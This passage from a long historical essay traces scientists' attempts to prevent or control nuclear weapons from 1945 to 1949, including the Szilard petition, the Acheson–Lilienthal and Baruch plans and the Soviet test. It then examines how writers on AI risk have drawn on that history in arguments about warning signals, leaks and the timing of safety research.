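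At Oak Ridge the petition spread quickly until the Army stopped it, on the grounds that it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. Teller had it at Los Alamos but did not circulate it, because Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the source for these accounts, also traces the petition's route from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves. Groves sent it to Stimson's office in August, where an assistant filed it, and Truman never saw it. Ord writes that the petition stopped with Byrnes, but Byrnes seems more likely to have blocked Szilard's earlier memorandum.

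Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Lindemann to ask about a meeting with Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). The museum says that Groves hoped to find a breach of secrecy. He found nothing he could use. Project files later classed the petition's signers as "Important" or "Not Important", and few of them were able to continue in weapons work after the war.

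### Why the advice failed

The scientists in Chicago acted late. The U.S. Army's history records that by the end of 1944 officers had drawn up a list of possible targets and a squadron of bombers had trained to drop the bomb. The Franck committee finished its report ten days after the Interim Committee made its recommendation. The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), which coordinated British and American atomic policy, record that Britain consented on 4 July to the use of the bomb, almost two weeks before Szilard's final petition. But Bohr had seen both Churchill and Roosevelt by August 1944, almost a year before Hiroshima, so lateness cannot explain his failure.

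Secrecy inside the project contributed to the delay. Groves allowed workers to know only what their own jobs required, so many did not know they were making a bomb and could not have objected to its use. John Simpson, a young physicist at the Met Lab, recalled that scientists had worried since 1944 about the consequences, but that he did not know what Franck and Szilard were doing in the same laboratory. The Met Lab also had more time to think because, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) observes, it had finished its main task while Los Alamos was still trying to make the bomb work. Smith's *Case study* (1976) connects the shift in Chicago with the approaching defeat of Germany, which removed the original military reason for the project.

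By then, plans to use the bomb were already under way. Groves told Truman on 25 April 1945 that Japan had always been the expected target. The historian Robert Norris writes that Truman decided not to override existing plans, and Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption behind them. But Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Groves said that the President issued no formal written order to use the bomb.

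Wellerstein goes further and argues, against most scholars, that Truman misunderstood what he was approving. On 25 July Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one", and that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children. On 10 August, according to a Cabinet member's diary, he said he had ordered the atomic bombing stopped because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. If Wellerstein is right, it mattered a great deal that the scientists' advice was blocked from reaching Truman. Franck and colleagues had described the bomb as a means of "wholesale destruction of civilian life", and Truman might have reacted to that description in July as he did to the bombings after Nagasaki.

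In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis offer a more general explanation, arguing that the scientists misread where decisions were made and overrated how much expertise could influence them. Langosco quotes their conclusion that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". Szilard fits this explanation well. He had won authority in physics by being right in front of people who could check, and he expected officials to respond in the same way. Palladium contrasts him with Bush, who in 1940 spent weeks gathering support in Washington before he met Roosevelt, and then won approval for a new research organisation in under ten minutes. Bush admitted in his memoirs that this was "an end run" around the established channels, which he later forbade his scientists to attempt.

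Langosco accepts a weaker version of the thesis, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with, but is not fully convinced by the stronger one. A reader of his post objected that Bohr and Szilard were neither naive nor powerless, but faced a very hard task. The history supports that objection. Bush and Conant understood Washington as well as anyone, and they could not get a control policy adopted during the war either. Bard changed nothing even though he sat on the committee itself. Conversely, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch had no standing in 1940, when their memorandum persuaded the British government to investigate the bomb, and Mark Oliphant helped persuade the Americans to act the following year.

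Those outsiders were offering governments a weapon they wanted, whereas Bohr, Franck and Szilard were asking governments to give up an advantage during a war in return for an agreement that might never come. Some eminent colleagues also disagreed with them. The four members of the Scientific Panel, who had the access that Szilard lacked, recommended direct military use and urged that the Soviet Union be told about the bomb before it was used. The government followed the first recommendation. On the second, Truman mentioned to Stalin at Potsdam on 24 July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was atomic.

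## The attempt at international control, 1945 to 1949

International control of atomic energy became declared US policy on 15 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada announced that day that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons, that no country could keep a monopoly on them, and that the three governments would seek international control. Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to take much the same course in 1944, without success.

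James Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, took a proposal to Moscow in December. It was based on Vannevar Bush's plan to introduce international control in stages. Scientists would first exchange basic research. UN inspectors would then visit mines and plants while countries gradually shared practical knowledge, and at the end the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. But Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

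Byrnes's reasons had little to do with Bohr's. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the period's control proposals, he had taken a hard line until he realised that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets.

### Why inspection alone would fail

To prepare for the UN talks, Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, with Bush, James Conant and General Groves among its members. The committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity supplier; Robert Oppenheimer, who became the main author; and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks they produced what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and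 colleagues (1946) wrote that they had started with very different views and had expected only to list alternatives.

Like most people who had thought about the problem, the consultants first considered inspection. Countries would promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The consultants concluded unanimously that this would not work, because peaceful and military programmes follow the same steps most of the way. A reactor that supplies power can also make plutonium, so inspectors would have to find out what its owners intended.

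They also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. By one estimate, a single plant for separating uranium-235 would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank as well as check instruments. Barnard and colleagues feared that pure policing would attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they were watching, and could not look for a factory that used a method they had never heard of. A country that suspected its rivals of cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

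### An authority that owned the uranium

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would control the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onward. Only the Authority could refine them, separate uranium-235, run the reactors that make plutonium, and do research on atomic explosives. A uranium mine opened by a government would be illegal whatever its purpose, so its existence would serve as a warning, which the consultants called a "red light".

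Countries and companies could do everything else, some of it under licence. Barnard and colleagues considered small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine and research safe. They were less sure about large power reactors, but thought these safe enough if the authority treated their fuel to make it unsuitable for bombs. The authority's own reactors would have to make that fuel and would generate about as much power as the licensed ones, so about half of the world's atomic power would be an international monopoly.

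Inspection would continue, but mostly as a by-product of other work. When the authority's engineers visited a licensed power plant to give advice, they would see what was going on there. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to grant access.

The plan also moved away from wartime secrecy. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos, quotes Alex Wellerstein's view that Oppenheimer wanted control to rest on something other than secrets, since no amount of knowledge would make a bomb without uranium.

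### A year's warning

The consultants accepted that the authority could not stop a government from seizing the plants on its own territory, and that UN guards would be little more than a token. They wanted any seizure to be obvious and to bring no quick advantage. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government took those within its borders, others could take theirs. It would also keep as little bomb material in stock as possible. Under these conditions, they estimated, a country would need "a year or more" after the seizure to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

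The plan would in effect have given every government about a year between a clear sign that another country wanted bombs and the completion of those bombs. Wartime signs of a German bomb had been easy to misread, but a government that expelled the authority's staff from a plutonium plant would leave much less doubt about its intentions.

Secret programmes would be harder to notice, but Barnard and colleagues argued that a country would have to hide every step from the mine to the bomb, and that it could not conceal an effort large enough to be worth the risk.

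### The technical assumptions

The plan depended on uranium being both indispensable and hard to find. It has remained indispensable as the starting material for nuclear bombs. The consultants wrote that nobody knew how to reproduce on earth the fusion that powers the sun, and less than seven years later the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it, so making one still required uranium.

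In 1946 experts knew of only a few rich uranium deposits, such as the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore typically yielded 65 per cent uranium. By the 1950s it was clear that uranium was more abundant and much easier to find than advocates of international control had hoped, and Summerscales judges that controlling the mines was no longer workable.

The treatment, called denaturing, was supposed to make fuel useless for bombs by mixing the bomb material with another isotope of the same element, which is hard to remove. Uranium-235 can be diluted with uranium-238. In plutonium, the main denaturant is plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb fizzles.

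The government published the plan on 28 March 1946, and within two weeks it had to correct a public misunderstanding about denaturing. Groves called together twelve of the project's scientists, including Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg. Their statement, in the US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), said that denaturing would sometimes weaken a bomb without preventing it, and could not provide adequate safety on its own.

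Denaturing plutonium worked even less well than this suggested. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes that tests the plan's assumptions, points out that before the Trinity test, bomb designers had already thought of ways to reduce early ignition. American tests in the late 1940s showed that these worked, and plutonium from ordinary power reactors can make a bomb of several kilotons or more. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible, which is too strong for uranium, because a country with low-enriched uranium still has to enrich it further before it can make a bomb, and that takes time unless it already has an enrichment plant.

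The estimates of warning time therefore varied enormously with what a country had in hand:

| What the country starts with | Time to weapons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A small research reactor | Ten years or more for one bomb | Nuclear Policy 101 |
| Fuel from one large licensed power reactor | Two or three years for a small number | Barnard and colleagues |
| Denatured material and no separation plant | One to three years for a significant number | US Department of State |
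| Plants seized from the authority | A year or more for enough to influence a war | Atomic Archive |
| Denatured material and a separation plant ready to run | Some months | US Department of State |
| Pure bomb material and a finished device to put it in | Days or hours | Nuclear Policy 101 |

The estimate for seized plants is the time needed to build an arsenal, and a first bomb could come sooner. The consultants were thinking of a long war between industrial powers, in which a handful of bombs would not be decisive. A government worried about losing its capital city would have wanted to know how soon the first bomb could be ready.

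A year's warning would also have been useless unless other countries acted on it. Nuclear Policy 101 observes that the plan relied heavily on their willingness to go to war. The notes also question the fear behind the plan, that whoever struck first with atomic bombs would win. The economist Jacob Viner had disputed this in November 1945, arguing that a country with dispersed and protected forces could strike back, and that an aggressor who knew this might never attack. If Viner was right, the world could survive without the authority, though it would have to live with large arsenals.

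### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan to the UN. Baruch did not want simply to deliver a report that other people had written. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he also wanted to protect the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, and to keep a place for private companies. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between "the quick [the living] and the dead".

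Baruch kept the Atomic Development Authority but reduced its role, leaving mining and refining to private industry. Most importantly, he wanted countries to agree in advance on penalties for each kind of violation, with no country able to veto them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could each veto its substantive decisions. The Soviet Union was usually outnumbered there, so the veto was its main protection.

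Baruch also wanted the process to begin with a survey of uranium resources, including those in the Soviet Union. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this sequence as a hidden American veto, because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could withdraw without losing much after learning where Soviet uranium was.

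Baruch inherited much of this order, which people who blame him for spoiling a generous offer tend to overlook. Barnard and colleagues also put control of raw materials first. They left the date when the United States would stop making bombs to later negotiation, and assured their readers that the country would be ahead in atomic weapons if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition. Acheson's committee had even estimated that the first disclosures might save as much as a year for a country capable of building a bomb in five.

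### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that began with disarmament. Countries would agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would check that countries kept the agreement. Both would work under the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

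Gromyko's treaty would have required the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, to destroy them within three months, before anyone had a reliable way to find out what Soviet laboratories were doing. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviet government did not expect the Americans to accept, and made the offer for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. Baruch had more support among the other delegations. The US ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), passed on a Soviet press report that six delegations had announced their governments' approval of Baruch's proposals at the same meeting.

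### Who voted, and whether there was a veto

The Soviet position shifted slightly in the autumn. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov accepted that a control agency could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. On 7 November he cabled Stalin to suggest adding an institution for international control, created through the Security Council, to the Soviet disarmament proposal. The cable is among the Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. On 5 December Baruch put the American principles into a resolution and asked the commission to act on it before the end of the year.

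The Atomic Energy Commission then voted on 30 December, as recorded in a US government chronology in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation. The vote was ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, dates it to 31 December. Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council and say that people understood the Soviet abstention as an effective veto. But twelve countries took part, and the council had only eleven members. Canada sat on the commission but not on the council.

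The wrong date probably comes from the chairman's letter sending the commission's report to the Security Council. The agenda in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) dates that letter 31 December.

The Soviet Union did cast a formal veto, but eighteen months later, as the US Department of State (1948) recorded:

| Date | Body | What it voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Adopting its first report, with Baruch's principles | 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining |
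| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Approving the majority's plan in the commission's three reports | 9 to 2, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine against: a veto |
| 22 June 1948 | Security Council | Sending the reports to the General Assembly | 9 to 0, with the same two abstaining |
| 4 November 1948 | General Assembly | Approving the majority's plan | 40 to 6 |

*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported on the commission's last session for the *New York Herald Tribune*. Gromyko spoke first, in English, and said that removing the veto over punishments contradicted the UN Charter. According to the cable *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, Poland tried to delay matters, and Australia suggested that the two opponents abstain and list the passages they objected to. After lunch the Americans pressed for a vote. In his *Letter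 Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman (1947) called the result a tribute to the fairness of the proposal. Baruch left office on 4 January. He and Byrnes had disagreed about how firmly to insist on abolishing the veto, according to TIME's *Atomic Diplomacy*.

The talks went on for two and a half more years with little progress. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed periodic inspections, which the majority considered inadequate. By May 1948 the commission had declared a deadlock and suggested suspending its work. On 11 June the State Department told its UN delegate to get the matter through the Security Council before July, because Ukraine would chair the council that month and the Soviet Union would chair it in August. He was to use the debate to show the world that the majority's plan was sound and that the Soviet Union had refused it. If the Soviet delegate unexpectedly voted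 yes, the council should adjourn while Washington sent new instructions.

### Why the talks failed

Oppenheimer thought that Baruch had brought a negotiating position instead of a basis for agreement. Writing in 1948, he put most of the blame on Soviet non-cooperation, but he also criticised his own government for working through UN meetings instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. The veto clause was easy for Gromyko to attack, and Baruch gained little by insisting on it. The only real punishment for a country that seized the plants would have been the threat of war, and the commission's report said that a grave violation might give other countries the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, which they could have exercised without a vote.

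Dropping the clause would not have resolved the larger disagreement. Kihss called the veto the only major difference, but in the same session Gromyko repeated his demand for an early treaty banning the weapons, while the majority wanted the ban to be part of a complete control system.

The US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations. The tests were badly timed for a country offering to give up its bombs, but Gromyko had presented his plan before the first one, so they can at most have hardened a position the Soviet Union had already taken. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken in February, while the consultants were still working. In the same few weeks, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. These events made any concession to Stalin harder to defend in the United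 States, and probably made a tougher negotiator than Lilienthal more attractive.

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes documents from Stalin's personal papers which show that he and Molotov followed the UN talks closely. The Maryland archive's editors conclude that the two men did not necessarily think an agreement possible, or even desirable. Most of the papers come from the last three months of 1946, so they cannot show whether a better offer a year earlier would have changed Stalin's mind. That seems unlikely, since he had been expanding his bomb programme since Hiroshima. Baruch was also confident that he could wait because, he said, "we've got it and they haven't".

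Even two sincere governments would have had trouble deciding who should go first. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, the United States would learn the location of its mines and plants while still holding bombs that could destroy them. If the United States disarmed first, a hidden Soviet programme could continue before inspectors were in place to find it. Smaller steps would have helped with bombs and plants, which countries can hand over one at a time. But once the Soviet Union had shared a uranium survey, or the United States had described how to make plutonium, neither could take the information back. This problem explains more of the failure than anything Baruch added, because better wording could not have removed it.

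Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They caution that they had far fewer historical studies of the Soviet side than of the American one, and that a single case can't show what usually happens. If they are right about the causes, the episode is weak evidence that international control must fail, because the negotiators were trying to agree during the first months of the Cold War, when one side already had the weapon and the other was racing to build it.

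### Broad support with shallow roots

Zaidi and Dafoe were looking for lessons about governing powerful technologies, and one of their main findings is how far such a radical plan got. Governments seriously discussed giving the UN every uranium mine in the world, even though they had just refused to give it strong powers over anything else. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was possible because the bomb was so spectacular and because the end of the war had left international politics unsettled. The people who drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal plan believed it would work, and so did much of the public.

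The plan also won support from people who judged policy mainly by its effect on national power. Zaidi and Dafoe think such support may be essential, but they found that it was often tenuous or cynical. Byrnes turned to cooperation when threats failed. Groves signed the letter that recommended the consultants' work as a hopeful approach, although he expected the American monopoly to last for a decade or more. He gave up very little by signing, since according to the letter, the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at any specific time.

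Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and was negotiating only for propaganda, and that the Soviet government was doing much the same. The State Department's instructions of June 1948 fit that description well. It fits Baruch less well in June 1946, because he seems to have believed that the Soviet Union would have to accept his terms if he held firm.

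### What survived

American scientists had more success at home. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the Army backed and which would have given officers a large role in running atomic energy. Scientists from the Manhattan Project campaigned against it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and in August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the bomb factories under a civilian commission. Lilienthal became its first chairman. But the law also barred sharing information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The openness Oppenheimer wanted therefore depended on an international agreement, which was never reached.

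In December 1945 scientists in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public about nuclear weapons, and it still appears.

Some of the consultants' ideas returned in a weaker form. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to make weapons, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency inspects nuclear plants but does not own them. Its inspectors are supposed to detect any diversion of material early enough for other countries to respond, which is the same idea as the consultants' danger signal.

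Nuclear Policy 101 points out that today's rules allow countries to enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, an arrangement the consultants considered hopeless. Their pessimism was partly justified, since India and Pakistan received peaceful nuclear assistance and later built bombs. But the consultants did not foresee satellites, air sampling and other kinds of remote monitoring, which have made inspection much more effective than it could have been in 1946.

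### The Soviet test

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb. American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris within days, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The General Assembly had asked a committee of six countries to look for a basis for agreement, and a month after the announcement the committee reported that the two sides still differed fundamentally. According to ICAAD's chronology, the majority put world security above national sovereignty and the Soviet Union did the opposite.

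The date surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners, although some early forecasts had come close. In September 1944 Bush and Conant expected the American and British lead to last at most three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, and the Franck committee said much the same in 1945. Later estimates were less accurate. The consultants of 1946 wrote that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and Groves thought the Soviets would need another one or two decades. In July 1949, a month before the test, the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

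Groves expected a long delay partly because he believed that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore, an error similar to the one that had made international ownership of the mines look practical. His forecast also made compromise look like a greater sacrifice, since an official who expected the monopoly to last until 1960 would have seen the consultants' plan as trading well over a decade of military superiority for an uncertain promise. In fact, the United States had about three years of monopoly left when Baruch spoke to the UN, and the first disclosures would have shortened that period by a year at most.

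## How writers on AI use the episode, 2013 to 2026

If AI takes years to far surpass human ability, developers and governments will have time to work on alignment, though they may use it for something else. Writers who disagree about how that time would be used have cited the history of the bomb for more than a decade. Optimists tend to cite the years before 1945, when a few people saw the danger early, alerted a president, kept some results out of print and checked whether a test could ignite the atmosphere. Pessimists mostly cite what governments did after Hiroshima.

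### The argument for hope

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked whether the world's leading decision-makers would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts by people who worried about it. In the optimistic case he laid out, visible signals would come before powerful AI, decision-makers who saw them would take safety measures, and those measures would be enough. He credited the structure of this argument to Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher.

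All three steps have to hold, so someone who is 80 per cent confident of each, given the ones before it, should be only about 51 per cent (0.8³) confident that events will go this way. Muehlhauser doubted every step. He put the chance of no visible signals above 10 per cent, pointed out that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and thought their measures would probably fall short. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered his own question with "probably not".

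He also asked readers for historical cases that might test the argument, and suggested nuclear weapons, climate change, recombinant DNA, asteroids and the 2008 financial crisis, among others. MIRI later examined the nuclear case through Szilard, whom people had cited as having predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced the risk. Katja Grace checked that story in a 72-page study. According to MIRI's *New report*, which announced the study in 2015, she used primary and secondary sources and did two interviews, and nobody had separately vetted her conclusions.

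Grace found that Szilard had correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could play a critical role in the conflict with Germany. He had much less success in changing events. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. The letter to Roosevelt led to the Uranium Committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Her most favourable finding was that Szilard got many sensitive results withheld, which probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (averaged over the ways events might have gone). But Germany was so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference.

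Later research has weakened the finding about Germany, because Germany now appears to have been right to reject the graphite it could get. MIRI's summary also describes the secrecy effort as largely ending with Joliot's refusal in 1939, which leaves out the more successful efforts of 1940. Szilard probably had more influence on American journals, and less on Germany, than the summary suggests.

In his interview with Grace, the historian Alex Wellerstein called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". He thought a body like the Uranium Committee would have formed without Einstein's letter, and that serious historians give more weight to institutions, such as the physicists' system for reviewing papers and Bush's research office, than to individuals. Ord gives individuals more credit and thinks some may have changed the date of a working bomb by a year or more. Both treat Mark Oliphant's 1941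 visit to the United States as a turning point. A warning seems to matter most when someone with money is ready to hear it, and Oliphant brought the conclusions of a finished government study, while Szilard in 1934 had only a speculative patent.

Szilard also appears in current arguments for acting early. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that warns against building superhuman AI, retells how Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent and Rabi refused to call that remote. It concludes that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change, and that some disasters are averted because somebody forces a conversation in time. It rejects the stronger claim that every remote danger deserves attention.

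In this account Fermi "lost that argument", which simplifies what happened. He gave way in March 1939, but the Columbia papers came out a month later anyway. The site also includes the question of what physical reasoning lay behind his 10 per cent. When he gave that figure, nobody had measured whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, so a low number was defensible. Rabi's reply is sound even if Fermi's estimate was right, because Rabi objected only to ignoring a danger of that size.

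Anyone who tells these stories knows that the bomb worked. *Uncontrollable Super Powerful Explosives*, a dialogue between a "Gradualist" and a "Catastrophist" set before the bomb existed, asks readers to forget this and judge each side's argument on what people knew then. That is hard to do. One participant in the discussion of the dialogue treated a slightly more "runaway" chain reaction as a catastrophe the world had narrowly avoided. According to the Los Alamos figures, however, the Trinity bomb had about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed to ignite the air.

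### An easy test for governments

In 2014 the essayist Gwern Branwen retold nuclear history as a story about a future technology in a country called Nacirema ("American" spelled backwards). The government hurriedly uses a prototype abroad and kills many people. Experts expect the technology to grow more powerful over two or three decades, and think a hostile rival will need at least ten years to copy it. A famous genius proposes giving the rival an ultimatum to accept inspection or be destroyed. The politicians do nothing significant, the rival catches up in half the predicted time, and an arms race begins. Branwen then reveals that the technology is nuclear fission and the genius is the mathematician John von Neumann.

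Branwen meant this as a reply to Muehlhauser's hopeful argument. The physics behind nuclear weapons was well established, eminent specialists vouched for the danger, and Hiroshima had shown everyone what an early, weak bomb could do. Branwen argued that politicians still took no meaningful preventive action and would do worse with AI, which is harder to understand, more useful in civilian life and less likely to give a clear signal in time. The slow takeoff in the story is the development from a few heavy bombs carried by slow aircraft to mass-produced warheads on missiles. His warning period therefore begins in 1945, when nobody could any longer doubt that the bomb worked, and leaves out the harder problem that Lyman Briggs and his committee faced in 1939, when that was still uncertain.

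Readers criticised the ultimatum. One cited William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, according to which von Neumann favoured a surprise attack, while the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed an ultimatum as a route to world government. Another pointed out that the United States would have needed to put inspectors in every research institute of every possible rival and to destroy any country that refused. A third thought a war would have devastated Europe. It is hard to blame Truman for declining such a plan. Branwen called it a last resort that would probably fail.

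Branwen's real complaint was that governments found no better plan. They didn't, but the claim that they did "nothing meaningful" unfairly dismisses their attempt. The United States did propose international control, and Zaidi and Dafoe took the seriousness of the UN talks as a sign of how far a radical plan can get.

The comparison with AI also works only if nuclear technology was the easier test in every important respect, and it was probably harder in one respect because it arose in wartime. *Elites and AI* quotes the view that this origin made nuclear technology unlikely to be put to good use at first. A reader objected that the nuclear record had turned out reasonably well so far. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

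Branwen had anticipated that reply, writing that survivors would play down the danger because they had survived it. Survival is only weak evidence that the danger was small. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 1 per cent in each year after the Soviet test of 1949. The chance of avoiding war for the 77 years to 2026 would then be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 per cent. If the annual chance was only 0.1 per cent, it would be about 93 per cent, which is only twice as high.

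### Leaks and the timing of safety work

Ord uses Soviet espionage to argue against a proposal to make AI systems more powerful first and turn to safety and control just before they reach strong general intelligence. He estimates that even if a group's security were as tight as Los Alamos's, its key ideas would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A summary of the MAUD report reached Moscow in about two months, while news of plutonium's importance took about two years.

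Suppose making a powerful system safe takes a year, and leaks put a rival six months behind. A developer that leaves all the safety work until after its breakthrough will have done only half of it when the rival catches up, and will have to use an unsafe system or let someone else use one. If it did half the work beforehand, it can finish in time. Ord concludes that research on safety, control and ethics has to run alongside the development of AI.

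Ord himself raises the objection that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and that it had help that may not recur. He cites an estimate that about 150 people at Cambridge University belonged to communist cells. But he suspects that other convictions, such as a belief in open technology, could motivate leaks in future.

His own table of dates raises a more serious problem. The United States kept its lead in fission bombs for four years even though the ideas had leaked, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build factories. The gap for intercontinental missiles was only a year. A leak shortens a lead less when rivals lack the means to use the ideas than when they lack only the ideas.

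Ord's advice to start safety work early is sounder than his prediction of a short lead, because a developer who follows it loses little if the lead turns out to be long. The Manhattan Project took up its most alarming question early, when Bethe examined atmospheric ignition three years before the Trinity test.

Other writers draw on the same history to argue for restricting what AI researchers publish. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded with a fable to the founding of OpenAI, whose backers said it would advance AI for everyone's benefit. In the fable, physicists discover a bomb that anyone can make from Model T engine parts, and that destroys a hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. The elites mail instructions to every household so that no country can monopolise it, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. The fable depends on removing the need for uranium, which in reality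 kept bombs rare even after the Smyth Report had published much of the method. It is a good argument against openness only if dangerous AI turns out to be as cheap to build and as easy to get wrong as the bomb in the story.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* calls the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 a ready precedent for restricting sensitive AI research. It also acknowledges that the basic science behind the bomb was public and that atomic weapons "required infrastructure", which suggests that controlling factories and materials mattered more than controlling papers. Wellerstein told Grace about another drawback of the precedent. The people who set up wartime secrecy, and even the military planners, expected most of it to end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

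### Was the bomb a sudden jump?

The hopeful argument depends on visible signals, so it matters whether new technologies tend to arrive gradually. The bomb is the standard example of one that arrived suddenly. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, tested this by comparing how much TNT it would take to match a kilogram of each explosive. Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the first plutonium bomb about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend.

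The trend was very slow. A kilogram of gunpowder, known since about the year 800, has roughly half the power of TNT, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 had about 1.8 times. The plutonium bomb, weighed whole, had about 4,500 times. If explosives had kept improving at the old exponential rate, the wait for such a bomb would have been

1,142 years × ln(4,500 / 1.8) / ln(1.8 / 0.5) ≈ 7,000 years.

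A straight-line trend still gives more than 3,000 years. The picture changes when the measure is explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts collected these costs, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Plutonium bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Plutonium bomb, 1946, with the cost of the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
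| Arsenal the United States planned in 2013 | $400 |

By this measure the first nuclear weapons were no improvement. AI Impacts rightly calls the evidence weak. The figure for the cost of making one more plutonium bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the casing and fuse, so they understate the cost of conventional bombs. The uranium bomb cost much more per ton. At Ord's running cost of about $97 million for an explosion equal to 13,000 tons of TNT, it comes to about $100,000 a ton in 2014 dollars.

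Generals cared about other things more than the cost of explosive power. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress usually looks smoother on measures closer to what people want, but that nuclear weapons may be an exception when the cost of delivery is included. With the bomb, one aircraft could do what had taken a large fleet. Ord expects that other technologies may likewise advance suddenly on some measures and gradually on others.

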